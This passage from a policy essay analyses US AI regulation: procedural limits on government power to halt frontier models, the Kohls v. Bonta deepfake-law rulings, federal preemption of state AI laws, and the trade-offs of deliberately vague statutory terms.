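Procedural rules can partly make up for vague risk categories. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. A House bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require government reviews but limit each to 30 days, with one possible extension. MeriTalk reports that the developer could go ahead if officials missed the deadline. In California, a panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended in November that state officials be able to shut down a dangerous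 system when its developer refuses to act. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to establish safety standards, which would help developers predict when officials might use this power.

### Election deepfakes and Kohls v. Bonta

Laws on impersonation are also hard to write because a fabricated video can be political speech. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. That September Governor Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over them.

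The first law, AB 2839, restricted "materially deceptive" election content in the months around a vote. It covered fabricated media "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Parody was legal only if labeled in letters as large as the biggest text in the video. In Kohls's case, the label would have filled the screen. The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content.

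In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law while the case continued, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He found that it covered far more than falsehoods that cause a legally recognised harm. In August 2025 he struck it down on free-speech grounds. He held that the second law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

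The law's wording contributed to these rulings, although vagueness was not their central ground. Almost any effective satire of a politician is reasonably likely to harm his reputation, so a satirist could not tell what the law prohibited. A narrower law could cover only fabricated recordings that mislead people about when or how to vote. It would still apply to the New Hampshire call in President Biden's voice, but not to Kohls. A rule precise enough to survive in court would also miss many fakes that unfairly damage a candidate.

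### How a narrow federal definition can override broader state laws

Under the constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. A bill's definition of the danger and its preemption clause are separate provisions, so Congress can require very little about a subject and still bar states from regulating it.

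Suppose a state orders frontier developers to report how often people use their models for telephone fraud with cloned voices. The FRONTIER Act would not require such a report, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly all such fraud. But the bill's July version would stop states from adding incident-reporting duties, and a court could read that clause as blocking the state's order, in which case no one would have to produce the report. The state could still prosecute the fraudsters, since the bill leaves general laws in place.

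Which state rules a federal law blocks depends on the exact wording of its preemption clause. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred states from making rules "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. It held that states could not enforce guidelines on misleading fare advertisements, because advertisements relate to rates. A clause that blocked state rules "relating to" frontier models could be read just as broadly.

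Anthropic's draft has the same mismatch. It lists only three dangers as grounds for blocking a model, but according to Baker Botts, it would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which may cover more than those dangers. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws.

Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and that a federal law should preempt it. The point about cost is fair, and fifty definitions of catastrophic risk would also give developers less fair notice than one. So far, New York and Illinois have copied California's definition, so developers do not yet face conflicting definitions.

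Opponents want federal law to be a minimum on which states can build. When an earlier federal draft appeared in June 2026, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the news site ArcaMax that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Drafters could follow this principle by writing a law that blocks only state rules dealing with catastrophic risk, as the federal law defines it. But the scope of the law's override would then be as uncertain as the definition. A developer and a state could spend years in court over whether a reporting duty deals with catastrophic risk or with ordinary fraud.

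### The case for deliberate vagueness

Legislators sometimes use vague words on purpose. A phrase such as "materially contribute" can win votes from people who would not agree on a percentage. It also prevents a developer from designing a model to stay just below a published limit, and it can apply to dangers nobody had thought of when the law passed.

Early regulators may also not know enough to be precise. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the confidential testing framework partly for this reason. It compares frontier AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, science and regulation to become safe, and argues that no finished standard exists yet for the government to hide. It adds that officials have good reason to keep what they learn about hacking secret.

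The aeroplane comparison is a good argument against fixing detailed rules too early, but a weaker argument for secrecy. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published what had gone wrong and other manufacturers could learn from it. The government could also announce which kinds of model it wants to test without revealing how it tests them.

Vague terms have become riskier for legislators who expect an agency to define them later. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term, but it has to do so in the statute. The FRONTIER Act does this for some terms, such as what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. Its rulemaking section doesn't do this for "materially contribute" or "not publicly available", so judges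 would probably make the final decision about what both terms mean.

How much vagueness is tolerable also depends on what happens to a developer that misreads the rule. A company that misjudges a requirement to report anything that looks like a serious incident files an unnecessary report or pays a fine. The consequences are far worse when an official can take a product away from millions of users or an executive can go to prison. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court similarly asked for more precision where the penalties are heavier. The FRONTIER Act instead uses the same definition of catastrophic risk for a company's annual paperwork and for an emergency order to halt its model.
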